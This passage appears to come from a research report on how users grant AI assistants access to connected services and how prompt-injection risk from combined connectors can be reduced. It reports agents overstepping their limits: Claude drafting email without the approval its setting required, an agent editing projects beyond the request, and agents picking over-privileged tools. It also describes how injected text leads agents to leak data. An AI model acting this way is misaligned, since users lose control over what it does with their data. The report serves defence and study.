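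### What carries over to an assistant

The remedy from Fernandes and colleagues works because the rule exists before any data moves. An assistant chooses a route after the user makes a request, and may change it after reading a tool result. Participants in Cobb and colleagues' study averaged 26 rules each, and so had about 26 routes for their data. An assistant with 30 connectors that can all read and write has 870 routes from one service to another, and the user has approved none of them individually. Nobody can label these routes in advance the way Surbatovich and colleagues labeled published rules.

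This also makes permission requests at the time of use less effective. A phone asks for camera access when the user taps the camera button, so the user can see why. An assistant might read a bank statement in the morning and ask to post in a work chat in the afternoon. The request looks ordinary, but its safety depends on what the assistant read earlier. It would have to show where the message's contents came from to be as informative as the phone's request. One-time access also protects the user less, since the assistant may keep what it has read.

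Expiring unused permissions is the practice that transfers best to assistants. If people use only a third of their connectors, as they do with phone apps, a user with 30 could lose 20 without noticing. In the simple model used earlier, where every connector is both an entrance and a store, exposure would fall from 900 units to 100. The real benefit would be smaller, because the mailbox is likely to be among the ten that remain. Use is also harder to define for connectors than for apps. Android can check whether the user has opened an app, but an assistant may query a forgotten connector every night for a daily summary, and an automatic count would treat that connector as in use. Facebook's trouble with inactive users came from a similar confusion over whose activity should count.

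Google already reviews sensitive scopes for mail, so central review is possible there. But Google can compare a backup service's access with what backups need, while a general assistant has a plausible use for almost any scope. An assistant that sorts and answers mail would probably qualify as a productivity tool. Google would then review how its maker handles the messages, but not which bank, shop or chat connectors the user adds later.

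## Do people understand what they have granted in total?

Outside reviewers rarely see which connectors a person has combined, so usually only the user is in a position to judge the whole set. To do that, the user has to notice each request for access, understand what it allows, remember it, and foresee what the assistant could do with all the grants together.

Someone can be good at understanding each permission, remembering what they granted, or seeing how permissions combine, yet bad at another of these. One person might read every approval screen carefully but forget most of them within a year. Another might be able to list every connector from memory but never have considered that bank data could end up in a work chat.

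Most of the evidence comes from older technologies. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) studied people installing phone apps. *Understanding Users’ Knowledge about the Privacy and Security of Browser Extensions* (Kariryaa, Savino and colleagues, 2021) surveyed extension users. *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts* (Balash, Wu and colleagues, 2021) compared what people remembered granting with what their accounts showed.

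Two newer studies deal with AI agents. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), people trained an imaginary personal assistant. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), published in October, software practitioners described how they handle permission requests from coding agents. These practitioners probably know more than typical consumers about what a program can do with its access.

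| Study | Participants | Noticing | Understanding one grant | Remembering | Foreseeing combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt and colleagues | 308 Android users surveyed, 25 observed | Yes | Yes | No | Within one app only |
| Kariryaa and colleagues | 353 extension users | Memory of seeing a request | Yes | No | No |
| Balash and colleagues | 432 Google users, 214 of them surveyed again | No | Their own rating | Yes | No |
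| Wu and colleagues | 203 members of the public | No | Which data a task needs | No | No |
| Salerno and colleagues | 18 practitioners interviewed, 115 surveyed | Their own account | Their own account | No | No |

None of these studies directly tests whether people can foresee what an assistant's connectors allow in combination.

### Noticing a request

In September 2011, when Android still listed an app's permissions just before installation, Felt and colleagues asked 308 people what they had looked at before their most recent download. Permissions were mentioned by 17.5 per cent. People tend to overstate their caution in surveys, so the researchers also watched 25 others choose and install a coupon app on their own phones. The researchers introduced themselves as computer science students and did not mention their interest in security.

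Of the 24 people whose behaviour the researchers could count, four looked at the permissions, ten knew the list existed but did not look, and ten had never noticed it. The sample is so small that the true share who look could be between 5 and 37 per cent, but the result agrees with the survey. Three of the ten who knew about the list said they used to read it but had stopped. Another participant had once worried about apps that requested her location, but stopped worrying because so many did.

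Kariryaa and colleagues showed extension users the dialogue that Chrome displays before installation. About 35 per cent said they had seen it or something similar, 28 per cent said they had not, and the rest could not remember. Yet 85 per cent used an ad blocker, and most browsers make people confirm such a dialogue before installing one, so many participants had probably accepted a request they did not remember.

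Software practitioners report taking more care. Of the 107 who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent said they skim them and 21 per cent said they approve by default. Elsewhere in the survey, 70 per cent of the same people said they pay close attention to permissions. That figure is probably too high, because paying close attention to a request would seem to require reading it carefully.

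### Understanding one grant

In the Android survey, Felt and colleagues showed each person three permission warnings and asked what each would let an app do. Of the 302 people who answered all three questions, only eight got them all right. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct option and no wrong ones, though 53 per cent of answers included at least one correct option. Many people evidently knew roughly what a permission was about but not exactly what it allowed.

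The wording caused part of the trouble. Android put the permission to make phone calls under the heading "Services that cost you money", in larger type than the permission itself. About 32 per cent of people thought the permission let an app charge their credit card, nearly as many as the 35 per cent who knew that it let the app place calls. Knowing the app did not solve the problem. In face-to-face interviews, people explained the permissions of an app they already used, and on average they got 39 per cent of them right.

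People seem to judge a browser extension by its purpose. Kariryaa and colleagues asked whether an ad blocker can read the passwords people type on websites. It can, but only 41 of 353 participants said so, while 142 said no and the rest did not know. When asked about browser extensions in general, 54 per cent thought one could read usernames and passwords and store them elsewhere. Participants seem to have associated that ability with password managers, although an ad blocker needs much the same permission. Someone who judged connectors in the same way would expect a weather connector to have nothing to do with their bank balance.

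More specific wording did not reliably help. The researchers scored people from −5 to +5 on whether they recognised five things that the permissions allowed, first without a dialogue and then after seeing one from a randomly chosen browser. The average score was 1.69 beforehand, then 2.60 for people who saw Chrome's dialogue, 2.16 for Firefox's and 1.29 for Safari's. Only Safari's dialogue named passwords, phone numbers and credit cards. But it used the word "read" where Chrome's used "read and change", and several of the five abilities involved changing a page. People may have taken Safari's list as complete. If so, an approval screen that gives vivid examples of what a connector can do could leave users too confident that the connector can do nothing else.

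Balash and colleagues found that Google users' concern about permissions did not match the damage each could do. Users worried most about "See your personal info", which was also the permission they felt least sure they understood, and much less about access to mail, calendars and stored files. Some trusted an app because it used Google's approval page. One wrote, "It must be okay since it partnered with Google." This trust had some basis for mail, because two years earlier Google had begun to restrict and assess apps that read Gmail. But such a review covers one app and is made without knowledge of the others an assistant user has connected.

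The most direct evidence on assistants comes from Wu and colleagues, who collected 203 valid responses from 205 people in the United States. Participants saw requests that someone might make to a personal assistant, such as booking a flight. They picked the tools and data the assistant would need, then answered 20 questions about whether it could share certain data with a tool. They could allow or refuse each item, either permanently or just once. In five of the questions, the researchers mixed in data that the task did not need.

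Nobody made the appropriate choice every time, and all but 3 per cent shared something unnecessary at least once. People shared unnecessary items in about 78 per cent of cases when they wrongly believed the assistant needed them, and in about 38 per cent even when they recognised that it did not. They over-shared far more often than they withheld something the task required, although they were wary of passing on passport details or their children's names.

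Before collecting these results, the researchers asked participants about their privacy concerns, and they put a warning on every question. Both steps should have made people more careful than usual, but no real data was at stake. The researchers also decided what counted as "necessary", using a list of tools and the data each one needs, and a participant could reasonably disagree with their judgment.

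Participants' willingness to give permanent permission to share items from online storage depended on the task. They gave it in 28 per cent of cases for social tasks, 23 per cent for work tasks and 18 per cent for travel tasks, where the files included passport scans. A connector's grant, however, normally covers the same storage for all three kinds of task.

Practitioners rate their own understanding more highly. Of the 115 people Salerno and colleagues surveyed, 73 per cent believed they fully understood how their agents behave, yet 63 per cent had doubted whether an agent was doing what it claimed. Of those asked about permissions, 59 per cent said they would never let an agent access email or other personal information. This rule would restrict programmers little, because coding agents seldom need a mailbox, but consumers who want help with correspondence would have to give up the product.

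### Remembering past grants

Researchers can check what people remember granting only if they can see what those people actually granted. In spring 2021, Balash and colleagues asked 432 people whether they had ever given an outside app access to their Google account, and 52 per cent remembered doing so. Later, 214 of the 432 returned and installed a browser extension, which ran on their computers, read Google's list of their connected apps and added the app names to a second survey.

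Of those 214 people, 143 had at least one outside app connected. People's memory only weakly predicted whether they had one. Of the 95 who had answered "no" or "unsure" in the first survey, 52 (55 per cent) had an app connected, compared with 91 (76 per cent) of the other 119. Some of the remaining 28 may have remembered correctly and disconnected the app since.

The researchers then showed each person up to three of their own apps: the oldest, the newest and one chosen at random. A third of the people with apps did not remember authorising at least one of the apps they were shown. Half had not known that at least one could access their Google data. People remembered their oldest app slightly more often than their newest, so the time since authorisation does not seem to explain the forgetting. Many still used the oldest app every week, which may have helped them remember it.

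Several participants had deleted an app from their phone and wrongly assumed that this ended its access. The permission belonged to the Google account rather than the phone. Users can make the same mistake in more places with an assistant, because deleting a chat leaves a connector linked, and disconnecting the connector leaves stored memories behind.

Half of the people with connected apps had three or fewer, though one had 49, and the average grant was 285 days old. These are among the few figures on how many grants people accumulate. The sample was young and recruited online, and many of the apps were games with minor permissions, so the figures are a poor guide to how many connectors an assistant's user will have. But they suggest that a few people hold far more grants than most.

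Among people with connected apps, 56 per cent said they rarely reviewed them and 24 per cent never did. After seeing their list, 95 per cent of participants wanted a reminder at least once a year, though some probably said so out of politeness to researchers who had just raised the subject. Forgetting a permission also matters more with an assistant than with most linked apps, because the permission can go unused until the assistant uses it for something new, as happened with the "always allow" setting that Matt Robb had accepted in Muse.

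### Foreseeing what grants allow together

The closest thing to a test of this is one question from 2011. After the 25 Android users had gone through the permissions of an app on their own phone, Felt and colleagues asked whether that app could send text messages without their knowledge. Participants had the full list in front of them, so they didn't have to notice or remember the permissions, only work out what they allowed together.

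Nine answered correctly, 14 were wrong and two were unsure, which is no better than guessing. Three of the four people whose app could send texts said it could not, and 11 of the 21 whose app could not send texts said it could. Even a participant with some experience writing Android apps got it wrong, because he did not know that sending texts required a separate permission. To tell what an app cannot do, a person has to know which permissions it lacks, and Android had more than a hundred permissions.

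One participant thought an app could send a text by combining its access to personal information, phone calls and the network. This was wrong, because Android required a separate permission to send texts. For an assistant, similar reasoning is often right. If it can read a bank statement and post to a chat, it can post the bank statement without further permission. People who have learned from phones that each ability needs its own permission may therefore underestimate what an assistant can do.

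Even a single grant can cover more than the person giving it had in mind. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. The agent changed others too. Its permissions allowed this, but the practitioner had expected it to change only the project in the request.

A direct test for assistants would not be hard to design. Researchers could show one group a calendar, a bank and a chat connector separately, show another group all three together, and ask both what the assistant could disclose and to whom. They could then check the answers against a working assistant. Until someone runs such a test, the claim that people overlook combined risk is an inference, though a fairly strong one. Foreseeing combined risk normally depends on noticing, understanding and remembering the individual permissions, and people do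 badly at all three.

### Approving actions one by one, or setting rules in advance

Users may not need to foresee combinations if they can stop a bad action when it comes up. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested three ways to let them do this. The study measured what people approved rather than what they understood.

In August 2026, 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day. It sorted their inbox, got them to the airport and tidied their travel plans. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for the tasks they had given it. The other seven were overreach, such as reading their bank transactions for a travel budget they had not asked for.

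Participants used one of three designs:

- **Approval of each action.** The 34 people in this group allowed or refused all 18 actions.
- **Automated review.** A language model had judged the actions in advance. It let eight go ahead and referred ten to the 44 people in this group, including all seven cases of overreach.
- **Standing rules.** Before the day began, 35 people chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

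People who set standing rules in advance blocked less overreach than people who approved each action, although setting rules calmly might be expected to work better than answering a stream of requests. After adjustment for differences between actions and the order in which they appeared, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of each action (95 per cent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 percentage points less than automated review, but that difference was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for the number of comparisons, so it is only suggestive. Nearly all the necessary actions went ahead under every design.

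The rules participants chose explain much of the result. Of their 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and ten were "allow". The 35 people faced 245 cases of overreach in total. "Never" rules stopped 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. In the other 199, the assistant asked for approval. People explicitly approved 133 of these requests, which made up most of the 148 overreach actions that the assistant carried out under standing rules.

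| Overreach action | Approved: each action | Approved: automated review | Approved: standing rules, when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
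| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

The last column is not quite comparable with the others, because people who had chosen "never" for a category received no requests about it. These people were probably the most cautious, so their absence would raise the approval rate. But this cannot explain the whole gap. Across all 245 cases, including those that the rules settled automatically, the assistant carried out 60 per cent, against 40 per cent when people had to approve each action.

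The reason people approved more after setting rules is unclear, but they may have felt that a request which had passed through their own rules was already partly vetted. Some also approved actions they had earlier ruled out. Before the task, participants had said how they would want an assistant to handle examples of the same actions. In 56 cases, a participant who had answered "never" later chose an "ask" rule for the category and then received the request. Participants approved 24 of these requests. These approvals were not necessarily careless, since a specific offer of $12 insurance can look more sensible than the general idea of an assistant buying extras.

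"Overreach" here also means only that nobody had asked for the action, whether or not it did harm. Most people were happy for the assistant to call the airport, and they may have been right. The pattern remains when that action is left out, though the approval rates fall to 32 per cent with approval of each action, 40 per cent with automated review and 61 per cent with standing rules.

A larger doubt is that the study was a simulation, with no real money, accounts or relationships involved. People who do not mind an imaginary assistant reading imaginary messages might react differently to a real one reading their own. The session took about 11 minutes, so it could not show how people revise their rules after a bad experience. The automated reviewer referred every case of overreach to the user, which real ones will not always do. The rules were also so broad that someone who wanted the assistant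 to pay for a taxi but not for a lounge pass had no way to say so, which made "ask" a reasonable choice. This does not justify choosing "ask" for private information, where "never" would have blocked only overreach, but participants could not know that when they chose.

Yan also added 19 of the 35 people in the standing-rules group after the initial recruitment, without random assignment. Excluding them widens the gap between standing rules and approval of each action to 25.0 points, so the late additions did not create the result.

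The main limitation for combined risk is that people judged each action separately. In the script, the assistant read bank transactions in the afternoon and offered to publish a post in the evening, but the post contained nothing from the bank. A "send or publish" rule would have treated a post containing bank data the same way as this one.

Participants felt equally in control under all three designs. A user's sense of control is therefore poor evidence that a permission system protects them, and a maker that measures only satisfaction could miss the difference.

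### When approval becomes a habit

Consent fatigue is the tendency to approve requests with less thought as more of them arrive. A third of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues said they had become less careful over time, and people may underreport this. One interviewee said of repeated, similar requests, "after that, I stopped caring". Another said that clicking every ten seconds defeats the purpose of having an agent.

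In Yan's study, people who approved each action spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each. At that pace, an assistant that took 100 actions a day would interrupt its owner 100 times and take up 13 minutes of their attention. Standing rules cut requests from 18 to about 11, but they did not reliably reduce total time, which included setting the rules. The saving should grow over many days, since people set the rules only once.

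According to a figure that Salerno and colleagues cite, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93 per cent of requests. This is consistent with fatigue but does not prove it. If seven requests in 100 are unwanted, a perfectly attentive user would approve 93 per cent, and so would someone who refused seven at random. An approval rate is informative only when researchers know which requests deserved a refusal, as they did in the simulated day.

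Fatigue is also a problem for assistants that learn from past approvals and stop asking. Salerno and colleagues warn that a run of approvals may reflect tiredness or a deadline rather than a preference. If an assistant treated such a run as standing permission, it would keep acting on choices the person made while tired.

### What five commercial agents asked, and what users could take back

People can act on what they understand only through the settings a product offers. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five agents in late May and early June 2026: the Claude and ChatGPT chatbots; ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser; and two desktop agents, Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex. They gave each chatbot access to a new Gmail account and each desktop agent access to one folder. They then tried tasks under every available setting,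 withdrew the access and checked whether it had ended.

Claude let users set each operation to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". It sometimes created an email draft without asking, even when that operation was set to "Needs approval". The browser's log showed that the software had marked the request as needing no approval. When asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from the prompt, though a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence. The researchers reproduced the problem at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July.

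The user had chosen a setting that promised to ask, but the assistant could still create a draft without asking, and only blocking the operation altogether was certain to prevent this. Someone who counted on seeing every request would have misunderstood what the assistant could do alone. An unsent draft does little harm, though, and a user who has just asked for one might find a further question tiresome.

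Michael and Roesner found no way to permanently withdraw folder access from within Claude Cowork. New sessions started without the old folder permissions, but earlier sessions stayed in the history and regained their access when the user reopened them. To remove access permanently, a user had to rely on the operating system's controls, if it had suitable ones, or uninstall the app.

ChatGPT's chatbot asked about every action that had a permission setting, and the researchers found no way to approve any in advance. But ChatGPT's agent mode had no permission settings for its remote browser, and it could open Gmail there without the approval that the chatbot required. A user who had restricted the Gmail connector might not realise that the browser was a second way into the same mailbox. Codex was more open about its automated review, which was off by default and easy to disable, but a single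 setting covered every tool in a session.

Other products have had similar faults. According to Michael and Roesner's summary, Zhang and Wang surveyed 18 web agents and found that options for revoking permissions were sometimes missing or misleading. They also found that the access that took effect could be broader than the permission a user chose for one interaction.

Makers change these settings often, so the walkthrough describes these products only as they were in mid-2026. Muse and dots launched after it. Muse allows finer limits on a permission than Claude's three settings do, but it still offered the standing permission that caught Robb out. The walkthrough also involved only one mailbox or folder at a time, so it could not show how any of the agents behaved, or what they told the user, when several connectors worked together.

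### Can a user see the aggregate grant on one screen?

None of these studies describes an assistant that shows everything it has been granted on one screen, though none set out to find one. The closest thing they describe is Google's "Apps with access to your account" page, which lists every outside app linked to one Google account, with the permissions of each. Balash and colleagues used this page to check people's memories.

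One interviewee in Salerno and colleagues' study wanted a permanent place to see which permissions were active and how the agent was using their information. In the survey, 58 per cent of practitioners wanted lasting records of what an agent had done, and 46 per cent wanted a clearer view of what it had accessed.

A list of connectors would help users remember what they have connected, as Google's page did, but they would still have to work out what the connectors allow in combination. Someone looking at 30 names and their scopes is in much the same position as the Android users who could see all the permissions but could not tell whether an app could send a text. To show the aggregate grant, the screen would have to state outcomes, for example that the assistant can read bank transactions and post to everyone in a work chat without asking. It would also need to include access that does not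 come through connectors, such as a browser logged in to the user's accounts, and data that the assistant has kept from services the user has since disconnected.

Such a screen could easily become as uninformative as Chrome's warning about access to all websites. A warning that the assistant can send private information to other people would be true for nearly every user with mailbox, calendar and chat connectors. The warning would have to change when a new connector added to what the assistant could do, and show what had changed.

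Showing when each app was last used might be more practical. In the Google study, the odds that someone wanted to keep an app were about six times higher if they had used it recently, so people knew what they wanted to remove once they saw the list. Most had rarely or never reviewed their apps before the study.

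## What reduces the combined risk, and at what cost?

Safeguards that rely on users to spot dangerous combinations of connectors are likely to be weak. Developers can instead give an assistant fewer connections at a time, isolate connected services from each other, restrict where data may go, or train the model to resist hostile text. Phone and computer makers can block some kinds of access. Most of these remedies make the assistant slower or less useful. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that tests should measure wrongly refused actions, delays and the burden on users, as well as attacks prevented. Researchers have not yet agreed on common criteria.

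### Fewer connections at once

An assistant with 30 connectors rarely needs more than a few for one task. If it loads only those few, hostile text in an email can reach only them. In the growth model used earlier, ten separate sessions with three connectors each would total 90 units of exposure (10 × 3²), compared with 900 (30²) for one session with all 30.

How much unloading a connector reduces the combined risk depends on whether the next session starts without the assistant's memory of earlier ones, since unloading does not erase what the assistant remembers from the connector. The access grant may also outlast the task. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes between authorising each call correctly and limiting access over the whole life of a grant, and an assistant can do the first without the second.

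Loading tools on demand saves space in the context, but it is not a security limit if the model decides what to load, because models often choose more powerful tools than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which six of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30 per cent of the time. They did so more often after a temporary failure, according to *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026). Most researchers therefore put the limit in software outside the model.

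Meta's Agents Rule of Two, the 2025 design guide mentioned earlier, limits combinations directly. In one session, an agent may do at most two of the following without supervision:

- process untrusted content
- reach private data or sensitive systems
- change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three must have a person's approval or another reliable check, or start a new session with an empty context. A mail assistant could comply by reading only messages from trusted senders, or by writing drafts for the user to send. Either limit removes something people want. The rule is a design principle, so nobody can give a single figure for how many attacks it stops.

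The rule is also aimed at attackers. Shane Mac's bot could read his finances and post to Slack, which meets only two of the rule's three conditions. The rule would have let the bot run unsupervised unless text from a stranger was also involved.

MiniScope, a research system from 2025, looks for the smallest set of permissions that is enough for a task. It first works out which scopes include others, since "read and edit calendar" covers everything that "read calendar" does. It then takes the tool calls in the assistant's plan and searches for the cheapest set of scopes that permits them all. In simplified form, it minimises

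Σ *c*ₛ*x*ₛ, where every planned call has at least one granted scope that permits it.

Here *x*ₛ is 1 if the user grants scope *s* and 0 if not, and *c*ₛ is a cost that is higher for more powerful scopes. Suppose "read calendar" has a cost of 1 and "read and edit calendar" has a cost of 3. For a plan that only lists today's meetings, the lowest-cost choice is "read calendar". If the plan also moves a meeting, the lowest-cost choice is "read and edit calendar", which covers both calls at a cost of 3, compared with 4 for granting both scopes. The user then approves the selected scopes on a permission screen like those on phones.

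MiniScope's developers tested it on invented tasks based on ten popular applications and found that it made tasks take 1 to 6 per cent longer. That is a small delay, but users also have to answer its permission requests. Michael and Roesner, whose survey of 21 proposed permission systems includes MiniScope, note that users can change its permissions only between sessions.

A task can have more than one smallest set of permissions. For example, an assistant could find a flight time in either the mailbox or the calendar, and neither permission includes the other. MiniScope would choose between them by cost, but *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that MiniScope's developers do not discuss whether there is only one best answer. In this example, setting the costs means judging whether a person's mail or calendar is more private.

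For combined risk, the larger problem is that even the smallest set of connectors a task needs can be dangerous. For example, "Read my new messages and answer the plumber" requires access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. The assistant can't do the task if any of these is removed.

### Keeping connected apps apart

IsolateGPT, another research design from 2025, keeps the connections but runs each app in its own compartment, with its own language model and memory. A central hub passes the user's request to the right app. If the mail app needs something from the calendar, it must send a request through the hub, and the user decides whether to allow the exchange.

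If each connector has its own separate model, hostile text in an email reaches only a model with access to mail. The text could still do harm in the mailbox, but it could not use the bank connector without the user noticing. The IsolateGPT paper reports that separation added less than 30 per cent to the running time for three quarters of test requests. This protection did not require removing any connectors.

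The main drawback of separating services is that the user has to answer more questions. The user can allow an exchange between services once or permanently. Someone who permanently allows mail to reach the calendar, the calendar to reach the chat and the bank to reach the mailbox has undone much of the separation. Separation works best for people whose tasks seldom involve more than one service, but they also have the least use for a general assistant.

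ACE (Abstract-Concrete-Execute), from 2026, also protects the planning stage. The system first writes an abstract plan, such as "find a free evening, then book a table", from the user's request alone. It doesn't read any app's description at this stage, so a malicious app can't add itself to this abstract plan. The system then matches each step to an installed app, checks the plan against rules about where data may flow, and runs it with the apps isolated from one another.

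ACE's developers found that a malicious app could still interfere with planning in IsolateGPT. ACE resisted those attacks and the attacks in two public benchmarks. But a fixed plan suits "book a table on my free evening", which has the same steps whatever the calendar contains, better than "deal with whatever the school has sent", where the steps depend on the message. Michael and Roesner also don't class ACE's enforcement as fully predictable, because a language model generates part of the enforcement code.

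Separating agents needs the same care as separating apps. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) examines how the permissions of several agents in a company can combine. Limiting each agent individually does not address this problem. Mac's bots showed that one person's agents can have it too.

### Data labels

Information-flow control lets services work together but restricts where their data can end up. The software labels each piece of data and checks the label before the data leaves. Suppose a user who has connected their bank and a work chat with 12 members asks whether their bank balance will cover Friday's rent.

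1. The bank connector returns the balance. The software labels it with the people who may see it, in this case only the user.
2. The calendar returns an entry with the amount of the rent. The user shares this calendar with a partner, so the label lists both of them.
3. The assistant subtracts the rent from the balance. The answer depends on both pieces of data, so only someone on both lists may see it. That leaves the user.
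4. The assistant shows the user the answer. The user is on the list, so the software allows this.
5. If the assistant tries to post the answer in the work chat, the software finds that the other members are not on the list. It blocks the post or asks the user to make an exception.

Let *R*(*x*) be the set of people who may see *x*. Anything the assistant works out from *a* and *b* gets the label *R*(*a*) ∩ *R*(*b*). The software lets *x* go to an audience *A* only if *A* ⊆ *R*(*x*).

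The software runs the same check whether the model followed a stranger's instruction or misjudged what the user wanted. The wording of the message cannot change the result, because the check only compares lists of people.

Many systems add a trust label, much like the integrity labels in the IFTTT study. Anything derived from untrusted data is also labeled untrusted, so the software can stop it from determining, for example, who receives a payment.

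The drawback is that the restrictions also apply to unrelated output. A language model's answer may depend on anything in its context, so after the model has read the balance, the software has to treat everything the model writes as private. If the user then asked the model to post the canteen menu to the work chat, the software would block that too.

The earlier expense report, in which the assistant revealed a possible job search, shows both the benefit and the drawback. If only the user may see the search history, the same restriction applies to the assistant's conclusion about a new job, so it can't go to the manager. But the restaurant charge comes from a private bank statement, so the software would also block the ordinary expense report until the user released it, which adds to consent fatigue.

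Someone also has to choose the labels. In the systems Michael and Roesner reviewed, users could often label their own requests but not the outside data or the tools. A default label for bank data is easy to choose, but one for a shared folder or a group chat depends on facts that the software may not have.

### CaMeL, FIDES and their successors

CaMeL, described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), limits the spread of restrictions by using two language models. A privileged model sees the user's request but none of the outside data, and writes the plan as a short computer program. A quarantined model reads the emails and web pages but has no tools. It can extract a date or an address and return it to the program.

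A separate interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks a security policy before every tool call (*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, 2025). In the rent example, the privileged model could write a program that compares the two numbers without seeing the balance itself. The restriction would apply only to the balance and the answer, so the program could still post the canteen menu.

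The usual test for such systems is *AgentDojo* (2024), a set of 97 simulated tasks involving mail, banking, travel and workplace chat, with 629 security test cases. CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84 per cent for the same kind of agent without a defence. It also processed nearly three times as much text, which makes each task slower and more expensive.

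*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL did substantially better on security than simpler defences, such as filtering the available tools, marking untrusted text or repeating the user's request after it. The paper describes the loss of usefulness as comparatively modest and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. That seems likely, since the 77 per cent figure dates from 2025 and later models could probably complete more of the tasks, but a comparison on the strongest models of late 2026 is hard to find.

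AgentDojo used relatively simple attacks and suggested that others add harder ones. Their simplicity matters less for CaMeL than for a defence that relies on the model recognising an attack, because the interpreter's check does not depend on how persuasive the text is. The tasks are a greater limitation, because a score on 97 short tasks in small simulated settings is weak evidence of how often CaMeL would frustrate someone with 30 real connectors and a year of correspondence.

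CaMeL has more trouble when the plan depends on what a message contains. It can forward an invoice to an accountant, but the privileged model can't write a program from a request to "do what this email asks". The quarantined model can also misread a page or repeat a false statement from it. The interpreter keeps the resulting answer from going to the wrong person but can't correct it.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system from Microsoft researchers that lets the assistant plan as it goes. FIDES stores a tool result under a name, which the planning model can pass to another tool without reading the contents. If the model has to read them, the restrictions on those contents then apply to the rest of its work. FIDES can also have an isolated model answer a narrow question about the contents, such as a yes-or-no question,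 which leaves little room for a hidden instruction. In its developers' AgentDojo tests, FIDES completed a broad range of tasks while enforcing its policies.

CaMeL and FIDES apply the same policies to every user, but later systems have tried to give users more say. PRUDENTIA, built on FIDES in 2026, lets a person override its default policies for a particular request. Michael and Roesner rank it as one of the two systems closest to combining precise rules, predictable enforcement and little work for the user, but it prompts users so often that it falls short on keeping their work low. GAAP checks the flow of data in the code that an agent writes for each task and remembers the user's decisions. Of the 21 systems, only GAAP was designed for people who may not want the assistant's maker to receive their data.

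None of the 21 combined all three qualities. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission after setting it, a feature every consumer product needs. Eleven stated their policies formally, but none had a mathematical proof that the code enforcing them was correct, so any guarantee depends on software that may have ordinary bugs.

### Closing the outward channel

A simpler method is to accept that hostile text will sometimes influence the model and to restrict what data it can send out. In June 2026 OpenAI began offering Lockdown Mode to personal accounts, including free ones. It limits the network requests through which ChatGPT could pass sensitive data to an attacker. Willison welcomed it because its limits are fixed and don't rely on another AI model's judgment.

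Lockdown Mode does not keep hostile text out of the context, so a planted instruction could still make an answer wrong. It also makes ChatGPT less useful. OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, said the mode was "not meant for everyone" and recommended it for people who face higher risk because of who they are or the data they handle. Willison concluded that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attacker.

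Fixed rules can have gaps too. Anthropic restricts which web addresses Claude may open, so that an injected instruction can't simply send Claude to an attacker's site with private data in the address. In July 2026 a researcher showed that this rule still allowed a leak of a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic closed the gap by tightening the rule. A company can repair a fixed rule exactly, with a more certain result than retraining a model would give.

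Closing web channels also does little about connectors meant to send information. If a user wants the assistant to answer mail or post to Slack, that channel has to stay open, and only a check on the contents or the recipient can prevent a bad message.

### Models that resist hostile text

Developers would prefer a model that never follows planted instructions, since this would barely inconvenience users. In August 2026 Anthropic published strong results for auto mode in Claude Code, its coding agent. In auto mode, a language model approves or blocks each action in place of the user. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most plans on 14 August.

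Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside company, to test Claude Code with 72 prompt-injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. An Anthropic employee said the company should have titled its article "defeating the lethal trifecta".

If the 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. But each scenario was attempted ten times on average, and repeated attempts at one scenario tend to have the same outcome. If each scenario counts as one trial, the limit is about 4 per cent. A true success rate of one in 1,000 would produce no successes in 720 independent attempts nearly half the time. At that rate, an attacker who could send 100,000 such messages would expect about 100 to work.

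Attackers can also adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks. Attacks tailored to each defence succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. This shows why a set of scenarios prepared in advance is a weaker test than a persistent attacker. The defences tested were older ones, and the result does not show that auto mode would fail.

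Willison would "love to believe" that Anthropic has solved the problem for Claude Code, but wanted more independent confirmation and doubted that auto mode could protect against some kinds of malicious third-party software. The results made Willison more interested in running agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Willison has long argued that stopping 99 per cent of attacks is not good enough for security, because an attacker will look for the one per cent that still work.

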